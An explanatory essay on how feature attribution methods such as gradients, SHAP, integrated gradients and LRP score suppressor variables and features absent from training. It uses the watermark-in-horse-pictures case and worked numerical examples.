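# Suppression and Test-Time Novelty as Explanations of Feature Attribution

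## What a high attribution score is taken to mean

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how important each input feature is to it. The features might be the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record. The model uses them to predict a target, which is the quantity or class label its developers trained it to predict. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Feature attribution is part of explainable AI, and one of its main uses is to check whether a model gets right answers for bad reasons.

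People usually read a high score as a sign that the feature carries information about the target and that the model learned to rely on it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for instance, describes a high-scoring pixel as one the network is "looking at". But a feature can also get a high score if it is what statisticians call a suppressor, meaning that it helps the model only by cancelling noise in other features. It can score high because it appears in the test image but not in the training data, or simply because it is bright. Researchers disagree about how often these alternatives explain a heatmap, and the best-known disputed case is a photographer's watermark.

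### The watermark in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty object classes. One was an older design, a linear classifier applied to a Fisher vector, which is a long list of numbers summarizing local edge patterns. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 80.45% and 81.60%, so no one could tell from these scores that they worked differently.

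For certain horse pictures, an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation put a neural network's highest scores on the horse and rider. It put a Fisher vector model's highest scores on the lower left corner, where there was a photographer's source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the data. They called the model's behaviour a case of Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. They concluded that attribution had revealed what the model learned, and added that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade and probably still would have without such methods.

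*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a horse-or-car task, which is not quite right. The Fisher vector model was a set of twenty separate detectors, and the horse detector classified pictures only as horse or no horse. The car appeared in a follow-up test by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the detector no longer found a horse. Then they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the detector detected a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

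To say that a model learned a shortcut, one has to show that the tag goes with horses in the data and that the model's output depends on the tag. Counting tagged pictures established the first, and cutting and pasting established the second. The heatmap was useful because it pointed to a corner worth checking. But a single model with a single training history cannot show whether that corner would have stayed dark if the tag had been equally common on pictures without horses.

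The neural network provides a partial control. It received the same picture with the same tag, and its heatmap did not highlight the tag, which counts against the idea that any conspicuous mark is highlighted under any model. But the two models differed in architecture, training data, and even the propagation rules that turned each model's output into pixel scores. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers saw a class-specific watermark highlighted and generalized that the method systematically exposes shortcuts. They then trained one network design under different watermark histories, a comparison the original case lacked.

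### One watermark in five roles

The competing explanations are easier to tell apart if the watermark stays the same and only how it appeared in the training data changes. For example, a model might sort pictures of horses from pictures of cars.

A feature is *informative* if, taken alone, it is statistically associated with the target. For example, if an archive stamps pictures because they show horses, someone who knows only whether a picture has the stamp can guess its class better than chance.

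A *confounded* feature is informative only because a common cause affects both it and the target. Suppose instead that the stamp belongs to a photographer who prefers horses and marks all his work. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the photographer to the stamp and another from the photographer to the class of the picture, with no arrow between stamp and class. The association depends on his habits, so a model that relies on the stamp will start to fail if he takes up cars. Clark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a confounded association just as well as a directly causal one, and that neither the model nor an attribution method can normally distinguish them, so someone who knows the field has to judge. Confounding is not always a defect. In their example, a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a medical scan. Those links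 are biologically stable, so a scan-based test that exploits them may transfer well to new patients.

If the stamp appears equally often on horse and car pictures, it no longer helps predict the class. But the stamp is translucent, and where it covers part of a horse it changes pixel values that the model needs, so detecting the stamp and subtracting its effect may make the model more accurate. The stamp is then a *suppressor*, a feature that is independent of the target but improves prediction by removing unwanted variance from an informative feature. The class and the stamp both affect the covered pixels, so in the causal graph those pixels are a *collider*, a variable caused by two others. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A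 model that predicts the disease may therefore need age to work out whether a reading is unusual, even though age alone does not predict the disease.

The stamp is a *novel* feature if it appears on a test picture but was on no training picture. The model had no chance to learn about it, so any response to it is a side effect of training on other patterns.

Finally, the stamp can be *salient*, meaning that it has bright strokes or sharp edges that stand out from fur and grass. We can measure salience from the picture alone, by pixel intensity or with an edge-detection filter. It can therefore accompany any of the other roles, so a confounded or novel stamp may also be salient. The tag in the horse pictures was confounded and also, in the words of Lapuschkin and colleagues, "easily identifiable", so that case alone cannot separate the two explanations.

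The same bright corner on a heatmap could come from a stamp that is confounded, a suppressor, or novel, and the right repair depends on which it is. If the stamp is confounded and the photographer's habits may change, the developer should fix the data or the model. If it is a suppressor, Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" the model would be unnecessary and might reduce accuracy. If it is novel, the training data contains no stamps to remove.

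### How the methods compute a score

The simplest score, used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score for a class such as "horse" would change if that pixel changed slightly, and pixels with steep gradients get high importance. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that the gradient describes how the output varies locally and does not explain the output itself. In their networks for the video game Breakout, the gradient was strongest around the ball and weaker on it, marking the places where the ball would have to be to change the predicted reward most.

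The slope can also be zero where a feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x no importance, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along the way. The user chooses a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of features, typically a black image, and the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. For feature i, with F as the model's output, the score is

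IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The factor in front of the integral has a side effect, though: a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero. Against a black baseline, a black pixel gets no importance whatever the model learned about dark regions.

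*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's earnings among its members. Put the features in some order. Start from the average prediction, with no feature known, then reveal the features one at a time and record how far the expected prediction moves at each step. A feature's SHAP value is its average move over all possible orders:

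φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. M is the number of features, f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and w(S) is the share of all orderings of the features in which the features before i are exactly those in S.

Computing f(S) requires filling in values for the unknown features, and these should ideally be consistent with the known ones. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent. For a linear model, the SHAP value is then the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Exact computation is infeasible for images, since even 100 × 100 pixels can be ordered in 10,000! ways. Gradient SHAP, a variant for neural networks, approximates SHAP values using gradients at random points between a reference input and the actual input.

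SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree about the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the minimum of two numbers, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the two numbers can be switched from baseline to input, and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

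*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the model's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron j holds some relevance Rⱼ and distributes it among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores are meant to add up to the output. Clark and colleagues tested two variants, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. With the usual setting of α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs that excited a neuron share twice its relevance, and those that inhibited it share the negative of its relevance.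 Since a contribution normally includes the input's own value as a factor, a pixel coded as zero receives nothing under either variant. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with Atari games, whose backgrounds are black, and switched to a different rule in the lowest layer.

*Deconvolution*, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, also works backwards through the network. It returns pooled values to the positions they came from, sets negative values to zero and applies the filters in transposed form, until it produces a pattern of pixels. Unlike integrated gradients, it does not guarantee that the scores add up to a change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can also give a score of zero to a feature that alone changed the prediction.

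### The statistical association property

None of these formulas contains the target. They use the model and the input, plus a baseline or a sample of other inputs in some cases, and the target enters only indirectly, through its influence on the model during training. The usual reading of a high score therefore needs an extra assumption. Haufe and colleagues state it as the *statistical association property*, a requirement that Wilming and colleagues had proposed earlier. A method has the property if a non-zero importance for a single feature always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

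eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

where eⱼ is the score of feature xⱼ and y is the target. The implication runs one way only. A method may overlook informative features and still have the property, so long as it never flags a feature that is unrelated to the target.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the main uses of attribution all assume that a feature with a high score is associated with the target. In debugging, for example, a radiologist who sees high importance on tissue unrelated to cancer might dismiss the model as wrong. If the method can also highlight suppressors, that may be a mistake, because the model may be using the tissue to remove noise from other features. Similarly, a high score on race or sex may mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features. Such a method also cannot screen for confounding, because a confounded feature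 is by definition associated with the target and the method cannot screen for association.

In scientific discovery, researchers look for possible new links, such as those between genes and a disease, and a suppressor has no such link. Advice on what to change carries a further risk. A bank's model might approve a loan if the applicant changed some entry on the form, but if that entry is a suppressor, changing it can alter the model's output without changing the applicant's real chance of repaying. Association with the outcome is necessary for such advice but clearly not enough, since a symptom is associated with its disease and treating the symptom may do nothing for the disease.

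Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LRP all lack the property, based on proofs about the way accurate models handle suppressors. A defender of these methods could answer that the property is the wrong requirement. Under one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, a feature must score zero if the model's function does not depend on it. The function does depend on a suppressor, so a high score describes the model correctly. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They say that most existing methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs that list. They object to the further inference that a feature the model uses is related to the target.

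Requiring a feature to be associated with the target on its own creates another difficulty. Two gene variants might predict a disease only in combination, with each independent of it separately. A method that flagged the pair would violate the property, even though Haufe and colleagues' own example of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of genetic factors. The conflict may be rare, since in most real interactions the individual features are probably also somewhat associated with the target. It hardly arises for the photographer's tag, where the question is whether one mark is associated with one class.

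## Theory: why accurate models use suppressors, and what attribution makes of them

The proofs that gradients, SHAP and the other methods lack the statistical association property all rely on suppressors, which psychologists studied long before attribution heatmaps existed. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst named them in 1941 after noticing that a variable uncorrelated with an outcome can still help predict it.

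A. J. Conger published a "revised definition" of suppressors in 1974. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) objects that the published definitions partly contradict each other and that some make sense only for linear models. It uses the causal graph to define a suppressor as any feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Under this definition, a suppressor can also be informative about the target. Horst's original case rules this out because the feature is independent of the target, which also makes the mathematics easiest.

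Martin and Haufe put numbers on this case with the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified model the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Now suppose the reading is 120. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the chance of diabetes is about three in four. If the patient ate 60 units, which is the average, it is below 1%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Breakfast therefore has the same role here as age in the blood-pressure example.

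The Shapley values that Martin and Haufe compute for this example are negative for large breakfasts. Someone who interpreted them in the usual way would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. This is *collider bias*. The reading is a collider, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes associated with each other even if they were independent before.

### Two features, one of them pure noise

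*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second channel picks up only the distractor, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. The two weights are equally large, although the second channel contains no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

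Real distractors are rarely so cleanly measured. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a version in which the noise in the two features is only correlated. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = z + η₁
x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The noise is independent of the target, so x₂ is too.

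Consider a classifier that computes x₁ − b·x₂ and predicts +1 when the result is positive. Substituting the definitions gives z + (η₁ − b·η₂). The choice of b affects the noise and leaves the signal alone, so the best b is the one with the least noise. The variance of the noise is

s₁² − 2b·c·s₁s₂ + b²s₂²

and it is smallest at b = c·s₁/s₂. This is the slope from a regression of η₁ on η₂. In other words, the classifier uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and then subtracts the estimate, which leaves a variance of s₁²(1 − c²). Because the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both classes, no non-linear rule can do better.

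Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change any prediction, so Wilming and colleagues scale them to a total length of 1:

w₁ = α
w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂
α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the informative feature. The noise variance falls from 0.8 to 0.288. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right with probability Φ(1/s₁), or about 87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both features, this rises to Φ(1/(s₁√(1 − c²))), or about 97%. A classifier that uses x₂ alone is right half the time.

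The weight on x₂ is a poor guide to how much x₂ helps. If we lower the correlation to 0.2, x₂ still has a quarter of the weight of x₁ but adds only about half a percentage point of accuracy. This is because the weight ratio is proportional to c, while the reduction in noise variance is proportional to c².

Wilming and colleagues say that users can't avoid the problem by looking only at the highest-ranked features, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. The neuroimaging paper has a similar example, with class means at ±1.5 in x₁ and optimal weights in the ratio 1 to 2. But a raw weight depends on the units of its feature, and in that example x₂ varies much less than x₁. If we multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, the suppressor has less than half the weight of the informative feature. With one informative feature and one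 suppressor of this kind, the suppressor's adjusted weight can never exceed the informative feature's.

With three features, a suppressor can rank first. Suppose two pixels each contain the signal, the same distractor, and a little noise of their own, and a third pixel, the suppressor, contains only the distractor. The best rule averages the first two pixels and subtracts the third, so the weights are ½, ½ and −1. If the distractor makes up more than a quarter of the variance of each informative pixel, the suppressor ranks first in any units. I expect this to matter for images, where a change in lighting disturbs many pixels at once.

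### What the methods give the suppressor

A test input with x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 1.0 and true class −1 has noise of 1.2 in x₁. That noise pushes x₁ above zero, so a classifier using x₁ alone would get this case wrong. The full model computes 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.71 × 1.0 = −0.57 and gets it right.

The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the gradient scores are 0.70 and −0.71 for every input. Deconvolution gives the same scores for a linear model. LIME samples points around the input and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs at those points, on the theory that people can read a linear model directly. The original model here is already linear, so LIME roughly recovers its weights, up to a constant factor.

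For integrated gradients, the slope is the same all along the path from the baseline, so the integral is just the weight and the score is

IGⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

With a baseline of zero, x₁ gets a score of 0.14 and x₂ gets −0.71. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores if we apply its basic rule to a single linear layer. A heatmap would therefore show x₂ about five times as strongly as x₁ and mark it as the main evidence for class −1. This is accurate in that the model would have been wrong without x₂, but x₂ alone predicts the class no better than guessing.

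The *marginal* version of SHAP is a shortcut that treats features as independent. It gives the same scores as integrated gradients, 0.14 and −0.71, because both features have a mean of zero.

The *conditional* version fills in each unknown feature with values that are consistent with the known ones. If we reveal x₂ = 1.0 first, the expected value of x₁ is about 1.01. The two cancel in the model, so the expected output stays at zero. If we reveal x₂ second, the expected output is 0.16 after x₁ and then drops to −0.57, a change of −0.73. The score of x₂ is the average of 0 and −0.73, or about −0.37. So accounting for the correlation only halves the suppressor's score. It also changes the score of x₁ from 0.14 to −0.20, so the class that x₁ appears to support depends on the version of SHAP.

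A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. For this input, the nearest point on the decision boundary has x₁ higher by 0.40 and x₂ lower by 0.41. The change in x₂ is slightly larger, although changing x₂ in the real world would not affect the target.

*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a model gets when we shuffle the values of one feature across the test cases. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error by 1.91, and shuffling x₂ raises it by 0.51. Shuffling x₂ also lowers accuracy from 97% to about 81%, which is worse than the 87% achievable with x₁ alone. The model still subtracts its noise estimate, but the estimate now comes from another case, so subtracting it adds noise. A *partial dependence plot* shows the average output as one feature varies and the others keep their usual spread. For x₂, the plot is a straight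 line with a slope of −0.71.

Wilming and colleagues give formulas for integrated gradients and counterfactuals that do not follow from their own definitions, so their values differ from the ones above. The corrected formulas still support their conclusion that every method discussed so far gives x₂ a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated, except for inputs where the terms cancel.

### Why faithfulness tests reward suppressors

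Researchers often check an attribution method with a *faithfulness* test. They remove the features with the highest scores and take a drop in the model's performance as evidence that the scores were right. In *pixel flipping*, a common version, they remove or obscure pixels in order of their scores.

In the two-feature example, removing x₂ by setting its weight to zero lowers accuracy from 97% to 87% and raises the mean squared error by 0.25. A method that highlighted x₂ would therefore pass the test, and one that gave it zero would seem to have missed something important. Some tests retrain the model after the removal so that it isn't evaluated on unfamiliar inputs. Retraining does not help here because no model can exceed 87% without x₂. Haufe and colleagues conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the tests have the same limitation as the methods they are supposed to check,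 because a drop in performance confirms only that the model uses the feature.

These tests also treat deleting a feature from the input as equivalent to the feature being absent from the world. Clark and colleagues point out that a model that learned to suppress a nuisance does not necessarily perform worse on data without it. In the two-feature example, if the source of the noise in x₂ disappears, x₂ becomes zero, x₁ loses the noise it shared with x₂, and the model is still right 97% of the time. Accuracy drops only if someone blanks out x₂ but leaves the shared noise in x₁. Similarly, a model that learned to subtract a translucent stamp may work well on unstamped photographs.

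### Methods that give the suppressor zero

The neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues also proposed a remedy for linear models. They distinguish a *backward* model, which extracts the signal from the data, from a *forward* model, which describes how the signal shows up in the data. The weights of a backward model have to amplify the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, and there is no way to tell from a single weight which of the two it is doing. So they convert the weights into an *activation pattern*, which for a model with one output is, up to a constant,

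a = Cov(x)·w, or aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features and f(x) is the model's output. Each entry is the covariance of one feature with the output.

In the example, the variance of x₁ is 1.8, of which the target contributes 1 and the noise 0.8. The variance of x₂ is 0.5 and the covariance of the two features is about 0.506. Therefore

a₁ = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 ≈ 0.91
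a₂ = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 ≈ 0

In general, a₁ = α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)) and a₂ = 0. Wilming and colleagues also get a₂ = 0, but their a₁ is smaller because they use the covariance of the noise alone, which leaves out the target's contribution.

The result is zero because the model has subtracted the part of the noise in x₁ that is predictable from x₂, which leaves an output independent of x₂. You therefore cannot learn anything about the output from x₂ alone, even though computing it requires x₂.

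Two other methods use the same fact. An *M-plot* shows the expected output given the value of one feature, with the other features varying as they usually do at that value. Given x₂, the expected value of x₁ is 1.01·x₂, so the two contributions cancel and the plot for x₂ is a flat line at zero. *FIRM*, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of that expected output, so it is also zero. Wilming and colleagues also discuss PatternAttribution, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the activation pattern, so it gives the suppressor zero in the linear case.

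| Method | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 | Slope of the output |
| LIME | proportional to 0.70 | proportional to −0.71 | Slope of a fitted linear model |
| Integrated gradients; LRP, basic rule | 0.14 | −0.71 | Share of the output for the test input |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.14 | −0.71 | Share of the output for the test input |
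| SHAP, conditional | −0.20 | −0.37 | Share of the output for the test input |
| Counterfactual | +0.40 | −0.41 | Change needed to reach the boundary |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 | Rise in mean squared error |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 | Rise in mean squared error |
| Partial dependence plot | 0.70 | −0.71 | Slope of the plotted line |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 | Covariance with the output |
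| M-plot | rising curve | flat line | Expected output given the feature |
| FIRM | above 0 | 0 | Spread of that expected output |

Wilming and colleagues say the successful methods work because they use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the others use only the model and the test input. Using the correlations is probably necessary but not sufficient, since conditional SHAP also uses them and still gives x₂ a score of −0.37.

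Shapley values are a borderline case when they are used to divide up R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, rather than a single prediction. Wilming and colleagues find that the suppressor then gets zero, provided that the full model's weights are reused for every subset of features. Martin and Haufe reply that this result holds only for that example and approximation. If we fit a separate model to each subset, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and x₂ receives half of the increase.

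*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, converts the weights of its prediction models into activation patterns before interpreting them, because the raw weights would make a connection that carries only noise look as important as one that carries the signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models.

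### True to the model or true to the data

Wilming and colleagues treat a high score for a suppressor as a mistake. The opposing view, already implicit in the axioms behind integrated gradients, is that an explanation of a model should credit every feature the model uses. Hugh Chen and colleagues posed this choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In the same year, Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for the marginal version of SHAP. Wilming and colleagues summarize their argument as showing that the conditional version is flawed.

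A possible objection to conditional SHAP is that it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model simply outputs x₁. If we reveal x₂ = 1.0 first, the expected value of x₁, and therefore of the output, rises from 0 to 1.01. If we reveal x₂ after x₁, the expected output doesn't change. Conditional SHAP therefore gives x₂ a score of 0.51, while marginal SHAP correctly gives it zero.

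The activation pattern has the same problem. For a model that outputs x₁, the pattern's entry for x₂ is the covariance of the two features, again about 0.51. The M-plot slopes, and FIRM is above zero. So these methods give the suppressor zero when the model relies on it fully and a positive score when the model does not use it, which is the wrong way round for someone debugging the model. The positive score also violates the statistical association property, because x₂ is still independent of the target.

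The zeros in the table therefore depend on the model being optimal. A model that gives x₂ slightly too little weight, perhaps because its developers penalized large weights during training, would leave some of the shared noise in its output, and x₂ would get a non-zero score. The neuroimaging paper says that a pattern is only as correct as the model it comes from, and the more recent paper by Haufe and colleagues claims the property for pattern-based methods only "under well-defined conditions". But I think this dependence on optimality weakens the case for these methods considerably, because real models are never exactly optimal.

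For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is exactly the covariance of each feature with the target, which one could compute from the data without training any model.

However, we cannot tell from the weights alone what a feature is for. Haufe and colleagues use the example X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the target Y. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly, so both weights are 1. But a model could also have two equal weights because it averages two independent measurements of Y, in which case both features are informative, unlike X₂ in the first case. Any method that uses only the model's function and the input has to treat the two cases alike.

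The example X₁ = Y − X₂ also shows that saying a model "uses" a feature is ambiguous. The output is always Y, so it is statistically independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues add that intervening on X₂ would not affect the output, which is true if X₁ responds to the intervention. For example, if X₂ is the heartbeat and a drug slows the patient's heart, both channels change and the changes cancel. But if the sensor for X₂ fails and X₁ stays the same, the output changes by as much as the reading of X₂ does.

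So whether X₂ should score high depends on what the score is for. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain should want the gradient, which scores X₂ as high as X₁ because the predictions depend equally on both. For a surgeon who wants to know where the brain signal comes from, X₂ should score zero, as it does with the activation pattern if the model is optimal.

### Features that are informative only together

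The gene variants that predict a disease only in combination have a simple mathematical counterpart. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips with values −1 and +1, and let the target be Y = X₁·X₂. The target is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ, which is the logical function exclusive or (XOR). Either feature alone predicts Y with only 50% accuracy, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe use this example to argue that scoring features one at a time is not enough. They print it with the values 0 and 1, but it doesn't work with those values, because the product is 1 only when both features are 1, which makes each feature informative by itself.

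For XOR, a perfect model computes x₁·x₂. Both versions of SHAP give each feature half of the output, as do integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Shuffling either feature reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. The activation pattern, M-plots and FIRM, which avoided crediting the suppressor, give both features zero even though the model is always right. Partial dependence plots do worst, since they credit the suppressor and are flat for both XOR features.

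As with the gene variants, crediting either feature violates the statistical association property. One could restate the property for sets of features, so that a method may highlight X₁ and X₂ together because the pair is associated with the target. But the restated property would also permit highlighting a suppressor, because an informative feature and its suppressor are also associated with the target as a pair.

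What separates the two cases is the direction of the causal arrows. In XOR, both features cause the target. In the suppressor example, the target and the suppressor both affect x₁. Martin and Haufe therefore argue that attribution needs causal knowledge, and they propose a modified Shapley value, called cc-Shapley for "causal context". An ordinary Shapley value measures how much a feature adds when we observe the others. Theirs measures how much it adds when we set the others by intervention:

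I(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here S is a set of other features, and do(S) means fixing their values from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over all sets S, using the standard Shapley weights.

The scores are what we would want in both examples. In the diabetes example, if we set the patient's glucose reading to 120 by hand, the reading would no longer tell us anything about the disease. There would be nothing for the breakfast to explain away, so the breakfast gets a score of zero. The glucose reading still gets credit, including for being more informative once we know what the patient ate. In the XOR example, if we set X₁ to +1, the target equals X₂, so X₂ gets credit.

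Martin and Haufe show that the correction can also matter for informative features. In one simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values make it appear to lower the risk. Its cc-Shapley values have the right sign. They also tested the method on real measurements of protein concentrations, taking the causal graph as known and using the protein PKA as the target. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA by itself, but its ordinary Shapley values are mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values stay positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores for real proteins.

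The method takes a lot of computation because it fits two models for every feature and every set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. It also requires a causal graph, which experts usually have to provide. A causal graph assumes that each variable means the same thing in every case. This is not true of pixels, because the pixel in the lower left corner may show grass in one photograph and a stamp in the next.

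Even where cc-Shapley can be computed, it does not settle the dispute about being true to the model, because its formula uses the target rather than the output of any particular model. If one hospital's model uses the patient's breakfast and another's ignores it, cc-Shapley gives the same attribution scores for both.

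## Theory: how a feature absent from training can receive attribution

Unlike a suppressor, a feature absent from training cannot have helped with any training case, so a high score for it must have another source, which depends on what exactly was absent.

An *unvaried input* is one that had the same value in every training case. For example, the lower left corner might be black in every training scan, but a new scanner later prints a serial number there. In patient records, it could be the entry for a drug that none of the training patients took.

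An *extreme value* is a familiar input outside its usual range, such as a reading from a broken sensor.

A *new pattern* is an unfamiliar arrangement of pixels whose individual values are ordinary. A stamp on a photograph is usually a new pattern, because the pixels under it have been both dark and bright in other photographs.

### Inputs that never varied

Take a linear model f = w·x + v·u, where x stands for the ordinary inputs and u is a corner pixel that was 0 in every training scan. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight. For v, the chain rule gives

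∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂f) × u = 0

No training case changes v, so v keeps its initial value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives this for linear regression. The initial value is normally a random number near zero, and any other value would fit the training data equally well.

If the pixel is 0.8 in a test scan, the output shifts by 0.8v. The gradient method gives the pixel a score of v, while marginal SHAP and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give it 0.8v. These scores describe the model correctly, because its output does depend on the pixel, but that dependence is an accident of initialization. The activation pattern computed from the training data gives the pixel zero, because the pixel never varies there and so has no covariance with anything.

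Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Clark and colleagues trained their watermark models with a learning rate of 0.005, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.001. They had 6,720 training images in batches of 64, which makes 105 steps per pass through the data and 10,500 steps in 100 passes. They used the optimizer documented in PyTorch's *SGD*, which adds the decay term to the gradient before it applies momentum. For our pixel the gradient is zero, so each step is

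g = 0.001 × v
m ← 0.9 × m + g
v ← v − 0.005 × m

Momentum carries each g forward into later steps, where it counts 0.9 times, then 0.81 times and so on, for a total of 10. Each step therefore removes about 10 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of the weight, and after 10,500 steps the fraction left is

(1 − 0.00005)^10,500 ≈ e^(−0.525) ≈ 0.59

So about 59% of the random starting weight remains. A weight that started at 0.10 ends at 0.059, and a new pixel value of 0.8 gets a score of about 0.047. Without momentum, about 95% would remain. Clark and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, so the real number of steps may be smaller. After 50 passes, for example, about 77% would remain.

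This only illustrates what ordinary training settings do to an unused weight. It isn't an estimate for the models Clark and colleagues trained, because those are convolutional and no pixel was always black in their training photographs.

The starting weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the score for an unvaried input should vary in sign and size when we retrain the model from different random starts. The average signed score would approach zero over many such models, but researchers usually measure overall importance by averaging absolute values, which would not cancel out.

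If u was always 1 in training instead of 0, its weight acts as a second intercept, and training changes it by the same amount as the intercept, ignoring weight decay. The weight's final value then depends partly on how common each class was, which has nothing to do with u. If the developer first subtracts each input's mean, as many do, u becomes 0 and the original derivation applies.

### From one weight to a network

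The same argument holds for the first layer of a fully connected network of any depth, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is a signal from the layers above multiplied by the input, and the input is zero. Training still changes the layers above, so they may amplify or partly cancel the leftover random response.

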